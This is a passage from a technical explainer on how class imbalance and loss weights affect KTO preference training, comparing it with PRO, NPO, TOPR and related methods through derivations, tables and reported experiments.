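Part of the reasoning concerns labels. If a developer builds KTO data by splitting preference pairs, the preferred response in each pair is labeled desirable even when it is only the less toxic of two toxic responses. A high λ_D would then teach the model to write mildly toxic text. Lowering the effective ratio weakens this effect, but it weakens the influence of good responses by the same factor. A developer who can identify the mildly toxic responses could relabel them as undesirable, which would reverse their effect and leave the other examples unchanged.

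The UltraFeedback results suggest caution about lowering the effective ratio too far. At a ratio of 0.75, the model lost 1.5 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on BIG-Bench Hard, and at 0.5 it lost 6.5 and 22.1. These benchmarks don't measure toxicity, so the lower ratios may have had benefits that the scores don't reflect. A developer who lowers the ratio for safety should still test whether the model has become worse at ordinary tasks.

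### Responses that raters disagree about

The loss weights also determine how KTO treats a response that some people like and others don't. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider a prompt with two responses, A and B, where most people prefer A. When the preferences are split into single labels, A is desirable in most of its examples and B is undesirable in most of its examples. They prove that with equal loss weights, the policy that minimises KTO's loss always produces A. The optimal DPO policy can be more likely to produce B if the majority is small enough and the reference model gives B a much higher probability than A.

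The proof assumes equal weights only in its last step, so the effect of unequal weights can be derived from the line before it. The result derived below does not appear in the paper, and none of the experiments described here tested it.

Let q be the share of a response's labels that are desirable, and let s stand for σ(β(r − z0)). Because σ(−u) = 1 − σ(u), a desirable copy of the response has the value λ_D · s and an undesirable copy has the value λ_U · (1 − s). The average value over all its labels is:

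q · λ_D · s + (1 − q) · λ_U · (1 − s)

= (1 − q) · λ_U + [q · λ_D − (1 − q) · λ_U] · s

KTO tries to raise this value. If the term in square brackets is positive, it does so by raising s, which means making the response more likely. If the term is negative, it makes the response less likely. The bracket is positive when:

q > λ_U / (λ_U + λ_D)

With equal weights, the threshold is one half, so KTO follows the majority of labels. With a λ_D of 13.33 and a λ_U of 1, the threshold is 1/14.33, or 7 percent. If 90 of 100 raters dislike a response, the ten desirable labels have a total weight of 133 and the 90 undesirable labels have a total weight of 90, so KTO makes the response more likely.

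Saturation can change the balance between whole classes, but it doesn't change which side wins when the same response to the same prompt appears as both desirable and undesirable. The two copies have the same implied reward, so they sit at the same point on the curve and their pushes shrink together. KTO also has no middle position for a divided response, since its value always rises in one direction. A loss based on log σ would settle in the middle, with s equal to q when the weights are equal. When the team trained a model on UltraFeedback with a loss of that kind, it scored 11.0 points lower on GSM8K and 9.4 points lower on BIG-Bench Hard than one trained with standard KTO.

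A threshold of 7 percent seems much more reasonable if most of the desirable labels are missing than if the labels accurately record what people thought. Suppose a share p of people originally liked a response, and a developer then discarded 90 percent of all desirable labels at random. For every 100 original labels, about 10p desirable and 100(1 − p) undesirable ones remain. With a λ_D of 13.33, KTO makes the response more likely when 133p > 100(1 − p), or when p is above 43 percent. This is close to 50 percent, so the weights come close to following the original majority.

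| λ_D (λ_U = 1) | Threshold as a share of the labels in the data | Threshold as a share of the original labels, if 90 percent of desirable labels were discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 91% |
| 10 | 9% | 50% |
| 13.33 | 7% | 43% |
| 15 | 6% | 40% |

Without reweighting (first row), KTO would make a response less likely after examples are discarded, even if 90 percent of people had originally liked it. Setting λ_D to 10 restores the majority rule exactly, and raising it to 13.33 or 15 adds a modest preference for responses that nearly half of people liked.

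This calculation assumes that desirable labels are discarded at random, so that a popular response loses the same share of them as an unpopular one. It also assumes that all copies of a response have the same reference point and that updates from other examples do not change the response's probability. Most importantly, it assumes that the response has several labels. In most datasets each response has only one, so the threshold applies less to single responses than to groups that the model treats alike, such as answers that open with a long apology. Members of such a group can be at different points on the curve, and for them the threshold is exact only at the start of training.

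A response can become more likely without becoming the model's most likely response. If 80 percent of people prefer A to B, a λ_D of 13.33 pushes up the probability of both responses, but it pushes A more than five times as strongly. Both can become more likely only if other responses become less likely.

Low thresholds can be reasonable even when no labels are missing. At an effective ratio of 1, the threshold equals the desirable share of the whole dataset. With a class ratio of 1:10, that share is 9 percent, so a response with 10 percent approval is slightly better than average. A developer with a weak model may want to promote its better-than-average answers, since it may produce almost none that most people like. The same reasoning supports a high threshold for data like the Claude ratings, which have four desirable examples for every undesirable one. There, the recommended effective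 ratios, from 1 to 4/3, put the threshold between 75 and 80 percent, so KTO would discourage an answer that 70 percent of raters liked, because the typical answer does better.

The weakness of this defence is that it uses one average for every prompt. Suppose answers to hard coding prompts typically get 5 percent approval, while answers to casual questions get 30 percent. With a threshold of 9 percent, KTO would discourage a coding answer with 8 percent approval, even though it is better than usual for its prompt, and encourage a casual answer with 15 percent, even though it is much worse than usual.

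When an imbalance comes partly from users' feedback and partly from discarded examples, a developer can handle the two parts separately. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention that λ_D and λ_U can serve as importance weights, which correct for a dataset that doesn't match the feedback the developer wants to represent. Suppose users gave 1,000 desirable and 2,000 undesirable labels, and a filter later removed 80 percent of the desirable ones at random. The class ratio is now 1:10, so with λ_U at 1, the rule for unequal classes calls for a λ_D of at least 10. KTO could then promote any response that more than a third of its original raters liked. A λ_D of 5 corrects only for the filter and keeps the threshold for promotion at half of the original labels, but it gives the undesirable class twice the total weight of the desirable one.

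## Where training breaks down: 99 percent of one class removed, or all of it

Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90 percent of the desirable examples. In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) discarded 99 percent, and KTO failed. The trained model won only 22.56 percent of its comparisons and produced many repeated and meaningless tokens, even though the team had adjusted the loss weights for the unequal classes.

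### Results with 1 percent of a class left

The team trained Pythia-6.9B, a research model from 2023, on Anthropic-HH, one of the three datasets used in the 2024 tests. Anthropic-HH contains about 170,000 preference pairs. The team split each pair into a desirable and an undesirable example, then discarded 99 percent of the desirable ones. This left roughly 1,700 desirable and 170,000 undesirable examples, a ratio of 1:100. In a second experiment, the team discarded 99 percent of the undesirable examples instead.

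The model first went through SFT on the dataset's preferred responses. It then made one pass over the remaining examples with either KTO or PRO-B, the team's own method for single labelled responses. The language model DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained model's answers with the dataset's preferred responses and picked the more helpful, harmless and concise answer. The table gives win rates in percent.

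| Examples left | KTO | PRO-B, default setting | PRO-B, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of desirable, all undesirable | 22.56 | 5.57 | 57.21 |
| All desirable, 1% of undesirable | 48.33 | 48.87 | 50.64 |

On the full dataset, PRO-B had a win rate of 53.37 percent with its default setting. Neither PRO-B nor KTO collapsed when undesirable examples were scarce. When desirable examples were scarce, PRO-B at first did even worse than KTO, and it recovered only after the team strengthened one part of its loss.

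The loss weights allow a fair comparison with the 2024 result. Guo and colleagues multiplied the loss of each rare example by 100, for an effective ratio of 1, and did the same for PRO-B. The 2024 run at 1:10 used an effective ratio of 4/3, which would require a λ_D of 133 here. Guo's team didn't test that value, but a third more weight seems unlikely to make a model that produced meaningless tokens give good answers.

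Other differences between the experiments make it impossible to say at what ratio KTO starts to fail. The 2024 run used Llama-7B, a mixture of three datasets and a different judge, and it compared KTO with DPO. Pythia may also be more sensitive to imbalance. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained both model families without SFT, KTO beat DPO on the Llama models but not significantly on the Pythia ones, and they suggested that a model needs a certain capacity before such differences appear. Neither team reported results for ratios between 1:10 and 1:100.

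KTO had one advantage in the 2025 test. The SFT stage used the preferred responses, apparently including those the team later discarded, so the model had already learned to imitate thousands of good answers that were missing from the KTO data. The model still lost the ability to write such answers during KTO training.

Guo and colleagues suspected that training had gone too far. They had started with the values of β that worked best on the full data, 0.03 for KTO and 0.003 for PRO-B. They reasoned that with less data, the best reachable model should stay closer to the reference model. But raising β tenfold and then a hundredfold didn't prevent the breakdown. They don't give win rates for those runs or report trying a lower learning rate or an earlier stop for KTO.

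### What large weights can't replace

Loss weights balance the classes only on average over the dataset. The model learns from one batch at a time, and when the ratio of desirable to undesirable examples is 1:100, many batches contain no desirable example. If the software draws examples at random, the chance of such a batch is (1 − p)^b, where b is the batch size and p is the desirable share of the data (1/11 at 1:10 and 1/101 at 1:100).

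| Batch size | Desirable examples per batch at 1:10 | Batches with none at 1:10 | Desirable examples per batch at 1:100 | Batches with none at 1:100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.9 | 5% | 0.3 | 73% |
| 64 | 5.8 | 0.2% | 0.6 | 53% |
| 128 | 11.6 | under 0.01% | 1.3 | 28% |

The 2024 experiments used batches of 32, so at a desirable-to-undesirable ratio of 1:10, about one batch in 20 had no desirable example. Guo and colleagues used batches of 64, and at 1:100 more than half of them would have had none. A larger weight on desirable examples can't help in those batches, because there are no desirable examples to apply it to. Training on them makes every response in the batch less likely, along with the features those responses share with good ones.

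A batch with one desirable example has the opposite problem. At the start of training, that example pushes with a strength of 100, against a total of 63 from the undesirable examples. The pushes on shared features cancel only over many updates, and the model changes with each one.

Gradient clipping can make this worse. Suppose the limit is 1, a batch of undesirable examples has a gradient norm of 0.5, and a batch with one heavily weighted desirable example has a gradient norm of 2. Clipping halves the second gradient and doesn't change the first, which cancels much of the extra weight.

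A developer can fix the batches fairly easily by using larger ones or by including a few desirable examples in each. Repeating every desirable example 100 times would also spread them across more batches. None of these changes adds a new desirable response, so the small number of different ones remains a separate limit.

Statisticians measure that limit with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally reliable average. For weights w, it is:

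effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

The next table applies this to 10,000 undesirable examples with a weight of 1 and an effective ratio of 4/3.

| Class ratio | Desirable examples | λ_D | Total examples | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 10,000 | 1.33 | 20,000 | 19,600 |
| 1:10 | 1,000 | 13.33 | 11,000 | about 2,900 |
| 1:100 | 100 | 133.3 | 10,100 | 305 |

Cutting the desirable examples from 1,000 to 100 while keeping 10,000 undesirable ones changes the ratio from 1:10 to 1:100. This removes only 900 of 11,000 examples, but the effective sample size falls by nearly 90 percent. Collecting more undesirable examples hardly helps. With 100 desirable examples and an effective ratio of 4/3, the effective sample size can't rise above about 306, even with a million undesirable ones. Each additional desirable example raises it by about three.

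Labeling mistakes also do more harm. If five of the 100 desirable labels are wrong, those five have the same total weight as 667 undesirable examples. With 10,000 desirable examples, the share of wrong labels would stay close to its long-run average, but with 100 it can easily be double or half that by chance.

Still, noise can't be the whole explanation for the collapse. The 1,700 desirable examples in the 2025 experiment, weighted by 100 against 170,000 undesirable ones, give an effective sample size of about 6,700, more than twice the figure for the 1:10 row above. PRO-B also reached 57.21 percent on the same data with the same class weights, so it was possible to train a good model on that data. The difference between PRO-B's worst and best runs was how strongly the loss held the model near its starting point.

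### How PRO holds the model back

Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) began as an attempt to fix a weakness in DPO, whose loss depends only on the difference between the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. If training lowers both rewards by 50, the loss stays the same, even though the model has become far less likely to write either response. The lost probability goes to other responses that nobody has rated.

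Guo and colleagues showed that DPO's loss, averaged over all possible pairs of responses, has the same gradient as the sum of two terms:

optimizer: −β · E[ s(y) · log π(y) ]

regularizer: ½ · E[ D( σ(β(r₁ − r₂)) ) ]

E stands for an average over responses or pairs of responses, and the formulas leave out the prompt. The score s(y) is the chance that people prefer y to another randomly chosen response, minus one half. The optimizer, which has nothing to do with training algorithms such as Adam, raises the probability of responses with positive scores and lowers that of responses with negative ones. D(p) is the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability p:

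D(p) = −½ log(2p) − ½ log(2(1 − p))

D is zero when p is one half, which happens when r₁ and r₂ are equal. The regularizer therefore grows whenever the policy changes some responses more than others relative to the reference model. It doesn't use the labels. Over all possible responses, it is zero only when the policy and the reference model are identical.

In practice, DPO computes both terms from the two responses in each pair. If the probabilities of both responses fall by the same factor, the regularizer doesn't change, so both can become less likely. PRO also includes the responses outside the dataset. Computing the regularizer for each of them separately would be impossible, so PRO groups them into a single "hyper response" whose probability is 1 minus the probability of the rated responses. This probability is extremely close to 1 under both models, so the hyper response has an implied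 reward of about zero.

For a single labelled response with implied reward r, the loss becomes:

−β · s · log π(y|x) + α · D(σ(βr))

Here s is ½ for a desirable response and −½ for an undesirable one, and α sets the strength of the regularizer. Leaving out the common factor β, the label pushes with a constant strength of ½, while the regularizer pulls back with a strength of α times the distance between σ(βr) and ½. For a response considered on its own, the two forces balance when:

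σ(βr) = ½ + s/α

The balance points below are calculated from the loss, using this equation at β = 0.003, the value used for PRO-B. The win rates are measurements.

| α | Distance of r from zero at balance | Win rate, 1% of desirable left | Win rate, 1% of undesirable left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 282 | 5.57 | 48.87 |
| 10 | 67 | 35.24 | 50.64 |
| 17.5 | 38 | 57.21 | 47.83 |
| 25 | 27 | 52.02 | 47.94 |

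In a response of 100 tokens, an implied reward of −282 means that the average token has become about 17 times less likely. At −38, the average token keeps about two thirds of its original probability. The default setting therefore lets the model move very far from the reference model, and mostly undesirable examples give it little guidance towards better responses.

The team found that raising β didn't help, however, although it should have, judging by the balance point alone. By that measure, a tenfold increase in β at an α of 2.5 brings the distance down to 28, about the same as raising α to 25. The team's explanation is that a higher β makes the regularizer reach its maximum pull sooner, but the maximum depends only on α. If the other updates push harder than that maximum, raising β can't hold the model back.

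Heavily weighted examples may cause some of these strong pushes. A desirable example with a weight of 100 pushes with a strength of 50, and the resulting update also changes the probabilities of other responses. An ordinary undesirable response can pull back with a strength of at most 1.25 when α is 2.5, or 8.75 when α is 17.5. The team's explanation is less detailed than this, and their experiment doesn't separate the effect of large weights from that of having few good responses.

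KTO has no such pull to bring a response's probability back once the model has moved it too far. Saturation shrinks the gradient but never reverses it, and the reference point z0 contributes no gradient because training treats it as a constant.

Saturation may also explain why a higher β didn't keep KTO training from breaking down. With β at 0.03, a desirable response whose reward has fallen 200 below the reference point has only 1 percent of its starting push. A weight of 100 only restores it to the starting push of one undesirable example. With β at 0.3, the push falls to 1 percent when the reward is just 20 below the reference point. Undesirable examples that far below have also lost their push, so they don't drive the model much further, but the desirable examples can't easily undo the damage.

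Guo and colleagues offer a similar explanation for a milder failure on the full, balanced dataset. In that run, with β at 0.1, the average length of the KTO model's responses grew from 113.6 to 235.6, and its win rate fell by 6.64 percent. They suggest that earlier updates had made some good responses so unlikely that KTO could barely learn from them later. They didn't test this directly.

PRO-B's best result, 57.21 percent, is the highest of four scores, each from a different value of α, while the 53.37 percent on the full data comes from the default α of 2.5. PRO-B might also have scored higher on the full data with a higher α. So although the result shows that PRO-B can recover from a severe imbalance with the right α, it doesn't show that a model learns more from 1 percent of the desirable examples than from all of them.

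The recovery also depended on finding that setting. A developer who tried only an α of 2.5 would have concluded that PRO-B handles scarce desirable examples worse than KTO does. When undesirable examples were scarce, the choice hardly mattered, with all four scores between 47.83 and 50.64 percent.

### Training on desirable examples alone

If one class has no examples, the effective ratio is meaningless and no weight can balance the classes. Weighting the remaining class only rescales the whole loss.

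With only desirable examples, KTO becomes very similar to SFT. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the two on the same data, with λ_D fixed at 1. All scores are percentages.

| | SFT | KTO, β = 0.1 | KTO, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.2 | 57.8 | 57.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.0 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.4 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 33.2 | 29.5 | 33.4 |
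| TyDi QA (questions in many languages) | 25.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 7.17 | 5.46 | 5.31 |
| Average | 29.7 | 31.1 | 29.6 |

At the lower β, KTO scores within about two points of SFT on every test. SFT pushes every training response up with the same strength, while KTO's push saturates, fading as an example moves away from the reference point. At a distance of 40, an example keeps 96 percent of its starting push when β is 0.01 but only 7 percent when β is 0.1. With a small enough β, the push is nearly constant, so KTO is in effect a slower way of running SFT.

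KTO's higher average at a β of 0.1 comes entirely from GSM8K. Without that benchmark, SFT averages 35.5 and KTO 34.8. KTO limits further training on responses the model has already learned, which may preserve some mathematical ability that SFT damages, but one benchmark is weak evidence for that. A developer with only good responses would usually be better off starting with SFT, which needs no reference model or reference point.

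### Training on undesirable examples alone

Hugging Face says a KTO dataset should in theory contain at least one desirable and one undesirable response, but that some users have successfully trained on only one kind. It advises a conservative learning rate when training on undesirable responses alone. It gives no results from those users, so it's unclear what they counted as success.

A lower learning rate limits how far the model moves before the data runs out, but it doesn't determine what the model writes instead. If training makes the answer "green" less likely, the lost probability could go to "blue", to "purple" or to a string of meaningless tokens, and an undesirable label on "green" is equally consistent with all of these outcomes. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of 5e-7, the bottom of the range Hugging Face recommends for KTO in general, and their model still collapsed even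 though the data included some desirable examples.

Research on unlearning shows this danger more clearly. Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain texts, such as private information. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to lower the probability of the unwanted text. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. When the model had to forget 5 percent of them, gradient ascent soon destroyed the model's general usefulness and left it writing gibberish.

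Gradient ascent keeps pushing with full strength even after the model has forgotten a text. The team's alternative, NPO, takes DPO's loss and removes the preferred response:

(2/β) · log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β)

The push weakens as a text becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. KTO's push on undesirable examples weakens in a similar way. The table compares the three methods at β = 0.1 and z0 = 0, with each method's push scaled to 1 at the start of training. The values follow from the loss functions.

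| Implied reward of the unwanted text | Gradient ascent | NPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1.99 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −20 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| −50 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

NPO and KTO both push down the probability of a bad response less strongly once it has become unlikely. But if training has accidentally made a bad response much more likely, NPO pushes its probability down almost twice as hard as at the start, while KTO hardly pushes it down at all.

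Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. In their experiments, NPO-based methods were the first to give reasonable results when forgetting half or more of the TOFU data, while earlier methods struggled with 10 percent. This suggests that KTO's brake should also make training on undesirable examples safer than plain gradient ascent.

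But a model that collapses more slowly will still collapse if training lasts long enough. NPO's strongest results also came from adding a second loss that trained the model on texts it was supposed to keep, so negative examples alone didn't produce them. Unlearning is also an easier goal, because the model has to forget something and otherwise stay the same, whereas developers use KTO to get better answers than before.

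Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, showed that a model can improve from bad examples alone if the loss contains a strong enough pull towards the reference model. For that case, their method maximises:

−(average log π over bad responses) − w · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The second term penalises the policy for assigning low probability to responses the reference model would write, and w sets the strength of this penalty. They call this weight β, but it has a different function from KTO's β.

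The team derived the pull from the goal of training rather than adding it as a precaution. Suppose the reference model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third is bad. Removing the bad answer and rescaling the other two gives 0.625, 0.375 and 0. The model can reach this target without any good examples, because the reference model's probabilities already show which other answers are plausible. But it can't learn whether the first answer is better than the second, so their ratio stays the same.

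The derivation also gives w as 1 divided by the share of the reference model's responses that are bad. In this example the share is 0.2, so w should be 5. If half of the responses are bad, w should be 2, the team's default when training on bad responses only. Their method uses a single w for all prompts, although the derivation gives a different value for each.

This share is a property of the reference model, and a dataset's class ratio may not match it. If half of a model's answers are bad and a developer discards 99 percent of the good ones, about 99 percent of the remaining examples are bad. Calculating w from those counts would give a value close to 1, half the derived value, so the pull would be too weak.

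In simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk, the team found that training on bad actions needed a w above 1 to work well and could quickly collapse without the pull. Training on good actions alone worked with or without it. They saw the same pattern when training Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, with a reward model that marked two of every four responses as good and two as bad. The model could learn from bad responses alone if w was high enough, but it learned faster from both kinds.

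These language-model results don't carry over directly to a fixed collection of thumbs-down ratings. The Gemma model wrote new responses throughout training, so the bad examples always showed its current mistakes. With a fixed dataset, the model may stop making the mistakes in the data and start making others that nobody has rated.

A robotics experiment by Abdolmaleki and colleagues did use fixed data. The team had recordings of a robot's 140,000 attempts to stack objects, and labelled the actions in only the first 40,000 as good or bad. Imitating all the recordings earned an average reward of 24, and training on the good actions alone earned 27. Imitating all the recordings while also training against the bad actions raised the reward to 77, and adding the good actions raised it to 93.

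The result depended largely on the unlabelled recordings. They came from a robot that had kept improving, so they contained plenty of good behaviour, which the bad labels helped to separate from the rest. The team acknowledges that the way it built the dataset makes the effect strong. Developers with almost no thumbs-up ratings may be in a similar position if they have many unrated answers, most of them good. They could use the unrated answers to keep the model close to its usual behaviour while training it away from the answers users rejected.

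Standard KTO would need an extra loss term, one that pulls the trained model toward the reference model, to learn from undesirable examples alone. For language models, Abdolmaleki and colleagues calculate this pull at each token from the probabilities that both models give to every possible next token. They consider an accurate calculation essential when all the examples are undesirable. KTO's estimate of z0 can't replace this term, even if the estimate is accurate, because it only determines where an example falls on the loss curve.

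## Whether losing desirable or undesirable examples does more harm

Guo's team found that KTO broke down when they removed 99 percent of the desirable examples but held up when they removed 99 percent of the undesirable ones. Jindal, Sang and colleagues varied the class ratio in both directions in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* and also found that losing desirable examples did much more harm. Other researchers argue that models learn more from bad examples than from good ones, and some have experimental support. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the value of a desirable example depends heavily on whether the model could already have written it.

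### A test on a diffusion model

Jindal and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which can fill in the masked tokens of a response in any order. The exact probability of a response depends on all of those orders, which is too much to compute, so they masked random parts of the response and used the model's predictions of the missing tokens to estimate a lower bound on the log probability.

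The training data, kto-mix-14k, has about 13,500 labelled responses converted from preference pairs, so it should start with about equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. The team cut the desirable examples in one series of runs and the undesirable examples in another. They set the loss weights to keep the effective ratio at 1. A judge model then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original LLaDA. It compared each pair in both orders, and an answer won only if it was preferred both times. Ties counted as half a win.

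The model trained on the full data with equal weights had a win rate of 65.9 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 63.7 to 68.0. Having fewer examples of either class lowered performance, but the drop was much larger when the missing examples were desirable.

The team ran this test on one model and one dataset and reported no repeat runs or error bars. The interval around the full-data result accounts only for variation from the choice of test prompts. Two runs that keep different random subsets could differ by more than that interval, especially when one class has only a few hundred examples left.

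### A preferred weight is not the value of more data

Jindal and colleagues linked their result to Ethayarajh and colleagues' report that KTO often works best when its weights give an effective ratio slightly above 1. But this can't explain the difference between the two series, because every run had an effective ratio of 1, whichever class was scarce. If KTO does better at 4:3, all the runs were below that ratio by the same factor.

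The best weight for a class does not determine how much more examples from it would help. Suppose 1,000 undesirable examples all show the same three mistakes. The model might learn as much from a hundred of them as from the full thousand, so collecting the other 900 would waste money. The best effective ratio could still be 1, because the model needs a strong enough push away from those three mistakes.

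In *MR-Align* (2025), which adapts KTO to make reasoning models more factual, performance dropped rapidly once the weight on undesirable examples exceeded 1.5. That is a reason not to overweight undesirable examples, but the paper doesn't show how many of them a developer needs.

The noise that large weights cause doesn't explain the difference either, because it is the same whichever class is reduced. Suppose the full dataset has 6,750 examples of each class, and a developer keeps 675 of one class and gives each a weight of 10. The effective sample size falls from 13,500 to about 2,450 in either case. With the team's batch size of 8, about 47 percent of randomly drawn batches would contain no example of the scarce class.

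When desirable examples are scarce, many batches show the model only what to avoid, and giving the remaining desirable examples extra weight can't replace the 6,075 missing good answers. With too few undesirable examples, the model trains on fewer kinds of mistake, but it still trains on all the good answers.

### Other explanations for the diffusion result

The judge's scores for the datasets' own responses suggest another explanation. Jindal and colleagues used the same judge to compare the test sets' desirable and undesirable responses with the original LLaDA's answers. All figures are win rates in percent.

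| | kto-mix-14k | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable responses | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| Undesirable responses | 47.3 | 40.0 |
| LLaDA after training on all the data | 65.9 | 62.3 |

On kto-mix-14k, the desirable responses were 20 points above an even match with LLaDA, while the undesirable ones were less than 3 points below it. The model therefore had a lot to gain from learning to write like the desirable responses, but might have improved little by only learning to avoid the undesirable ones. On UltraFeedback the distances are much more equal, at about 12 points above and 10 below. The team also trained on UltraFeedback but ran the imbalance test only on kto-mix-14k. Repeating the test on UltraFeedback would show whether the difference between the classes shrinks when the desirable responses are not as far ahead of the model.

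The win rate may also understate the benefit of training on undesirable examples, because a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one each count as one loss. If this training removes a serious failure from 2 percent of answers, the win rate can rise by at most 2 points, while a small improvement in style across all answers could raise it by far more. A developer who cares mostly about rare failures would do better to measure them separately.

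Undesirable examples may be less effective in this version of KTO than in the ordinary one because the team could compute only a lower bound on the diffusion model's log probability for each response. Raising the bound for a good response guarantees a higher minimum probability, but lowering it for a bad response may only widen the gap between the bound and the true probability. The team didn't test this, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Guo's team saw a similar difference with Pythia, which generates text from left to right and gives exact probabilities.

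Jindal and colleagues also replaced KTO's usual reference point with the average implied reward of each batch. On the full data, this raised the win rate by 5 to 9 points compared with using no reference point. But the average shifts toward the rewards of whichever class makes up most of the batch, so it may weaken the scarce class's influence in a way that ordinary KTO doesn't. Repeating the test with the standard reference point would show how much this matters.

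### The argument for undesirable examples

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that negative labels carry more information than positive ones. What makes one answer better than another depends on the reader, the situation and many interacting qualities, so no finite set of examples can specify it. Cheng considers errors easier to specify, because an answer either contradicts itself or doesn't, and a false statement about a capital city is false for every reader. Each prohibition rules out some possible answers, until nearly all that remain are acceptable. Cheng compares this to Karl Popper's point that one counterexample can refute a general claim, while no number of confirming cases can prove it.

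Applied to KTO, the argument is that an undesirable label rules out a whole region of responses, while a desirable label weakly indicates one good response among many. Cheng's position paper reports no new experiments and draws its evidence from earlier work, including a study in which penalising wrong mathematical reasoning, without rewarding correct reasoning, matched standard reinforcement learning.

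The argument applies better to explicit rules than to thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down doesn't show whether the user disliked a false claim, the length or the tone, and KTO lowers the probability of the whole response, including the parts that were fine. The argument also relies on the model's existing knowledge to supply good answers once the bad ones are gone, and training can damage that knowledge, as it did in the run by Guo's team.

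Cheng also cites KTO as support for the theory, describing it as weighting losses more heavily than gains, but KTO's default weights are equal and the effective ratios its developers recommend favour the desirable class. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to teach through prohibitions, and would leave them to positive feedback. A judge that compares ordinary chatbot answers largely scores these qualities, so the diffusion result doesn't contradict this narrower version of the argument.

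In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) varied the numbers of good and bad examples independently. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers. To answer a multiple-choice question, they scored each option by its log probability under the first copy minus its log probability under the second.

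Increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 raised accuracy by nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of correct answers raised it by less than 1 point on average. After training on all 6,615 questions, accuracy was 66 percent with correct answers alone and 81 percent with both kinds. Replacing the copy trained on correct answers with the untrained model gave a fairly similar learning curve, so most of the improvement came from the wrong answers.

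This finding is hard to apply to KTO, because the method behind it can choose between given options but can't easily generate an answer. The second copy also learns by imitating wrong answers, which is a stable form of training, whereas KTO has to make bad answers less likely in the same model that produces the good ones. Part of the gain may also come from the scoring rule. Accuracy reached 70 percent even when the "wrong answers" were unrelated sentences from another test, which can't have taught the model which scientific claims are false.

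Models learned more from plausible mistakes than from irrelevant ones, and this finding seems more likely to carry over. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", "salt water" is a more useful wrong answer than "is playing the piano". A developer with few undesirable examples should probably keep the mistakes that the model is likely to make.

### When wrong answers deserve most of the weight

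*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to KTO's setting among those that favour negative examples. Its method, TOPR, trains on a fixed set of single responses, each marked right or wrong. Llama 3 8B wrote several solutions to each of thousands of mathematics problems, and a program checked the final answers.

The team built two datasets of 50,000 solutions, one with 10 percent correct and one with 50 percent. They then subtracted a constant c from the rewards, which were +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one. This gives correct solutions a weight of 1 − c and wrong ones a weight of 1 + c, so in KTO's terms:

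effective ratio = (1 − c) · n_D / ((1 + c) · n_U)

With 25,000 solutions of each kind and c = 0.8, the weights are 0.2 and 1.8, which gives an effective ratio of 1:9. Accuracy peaked when correct solutions had 10 to 20 percent of the total weight, an effective ratio between 1:9 and 1:4. It fell markedly when their share exceeded 50 percent. The best share was about the same on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and it hardly depended on how many correct solutions the dataset contained.

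At the same effective ratio, accuracy was slightly but consistently higher when the team set the ratio by choosing examples than when it changed their weights. At 1:9, 5,000 correct and 45,000 wrong solutions did a little better than 25,000 of each with weights of 0.2 and 1.8. Replacing 20,000 correct solutions with wrong ones therefore did no harm here, the opposite of what Jindal and colleagues' result would suggest. Some of the small advantage may come from the weighting, which reduces the effective sample size of the 25,000 of each to only about 30,500 in total.

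But a KTO developer shouldn't copy the 1:9 ratio, because TOPR handles wrong answers very differently. It multiplies the push on a wrong solution by the ratio of the solution's current to its original probability, capped at 1, so the push fades quickly as the solution becomes less likely, while the push on a correct solution never fades. The table compares the two methods, with each push scaled to 1 at the start of training. The figures are derived from the loss functions, with z0 = 0 and β = 0.1 for KTO.

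| Example | Implied reward | TOPR | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesirable | −5 | 0.007 | 0.94 |
| Undesirable | −20 | under 0.001 | 0.42 |
| Desirable | −50 | 1 | 0.03 |

KTO keeps lowering the probability of a bad response long after TOPR has almost stopped, and it does much less than TOPR to raise the probability of a good response that has become unlikely. Le Roux and colleagues found that when correct solutions had little weight, training tended to make most solutions in the dataset less likely, including the correct ones. TOPR could recover from this, but a variant whose push on correct solutions also faded could not. KTO resembles that variant in this respect, so it probably needs more weight on desirable examples than TOPR does.

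By contrast, Asymmetric REINFORCE, a method from Meta for reinforcement learning with older responses, gives successes more weight than failures. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) explains the intuition: failures written by a different model, or an earlier version of the same one, are not especially worth learning from because the current model may no longer make those mistakes. A developer who trains on last year's thumbs-down ratings has the same problem.

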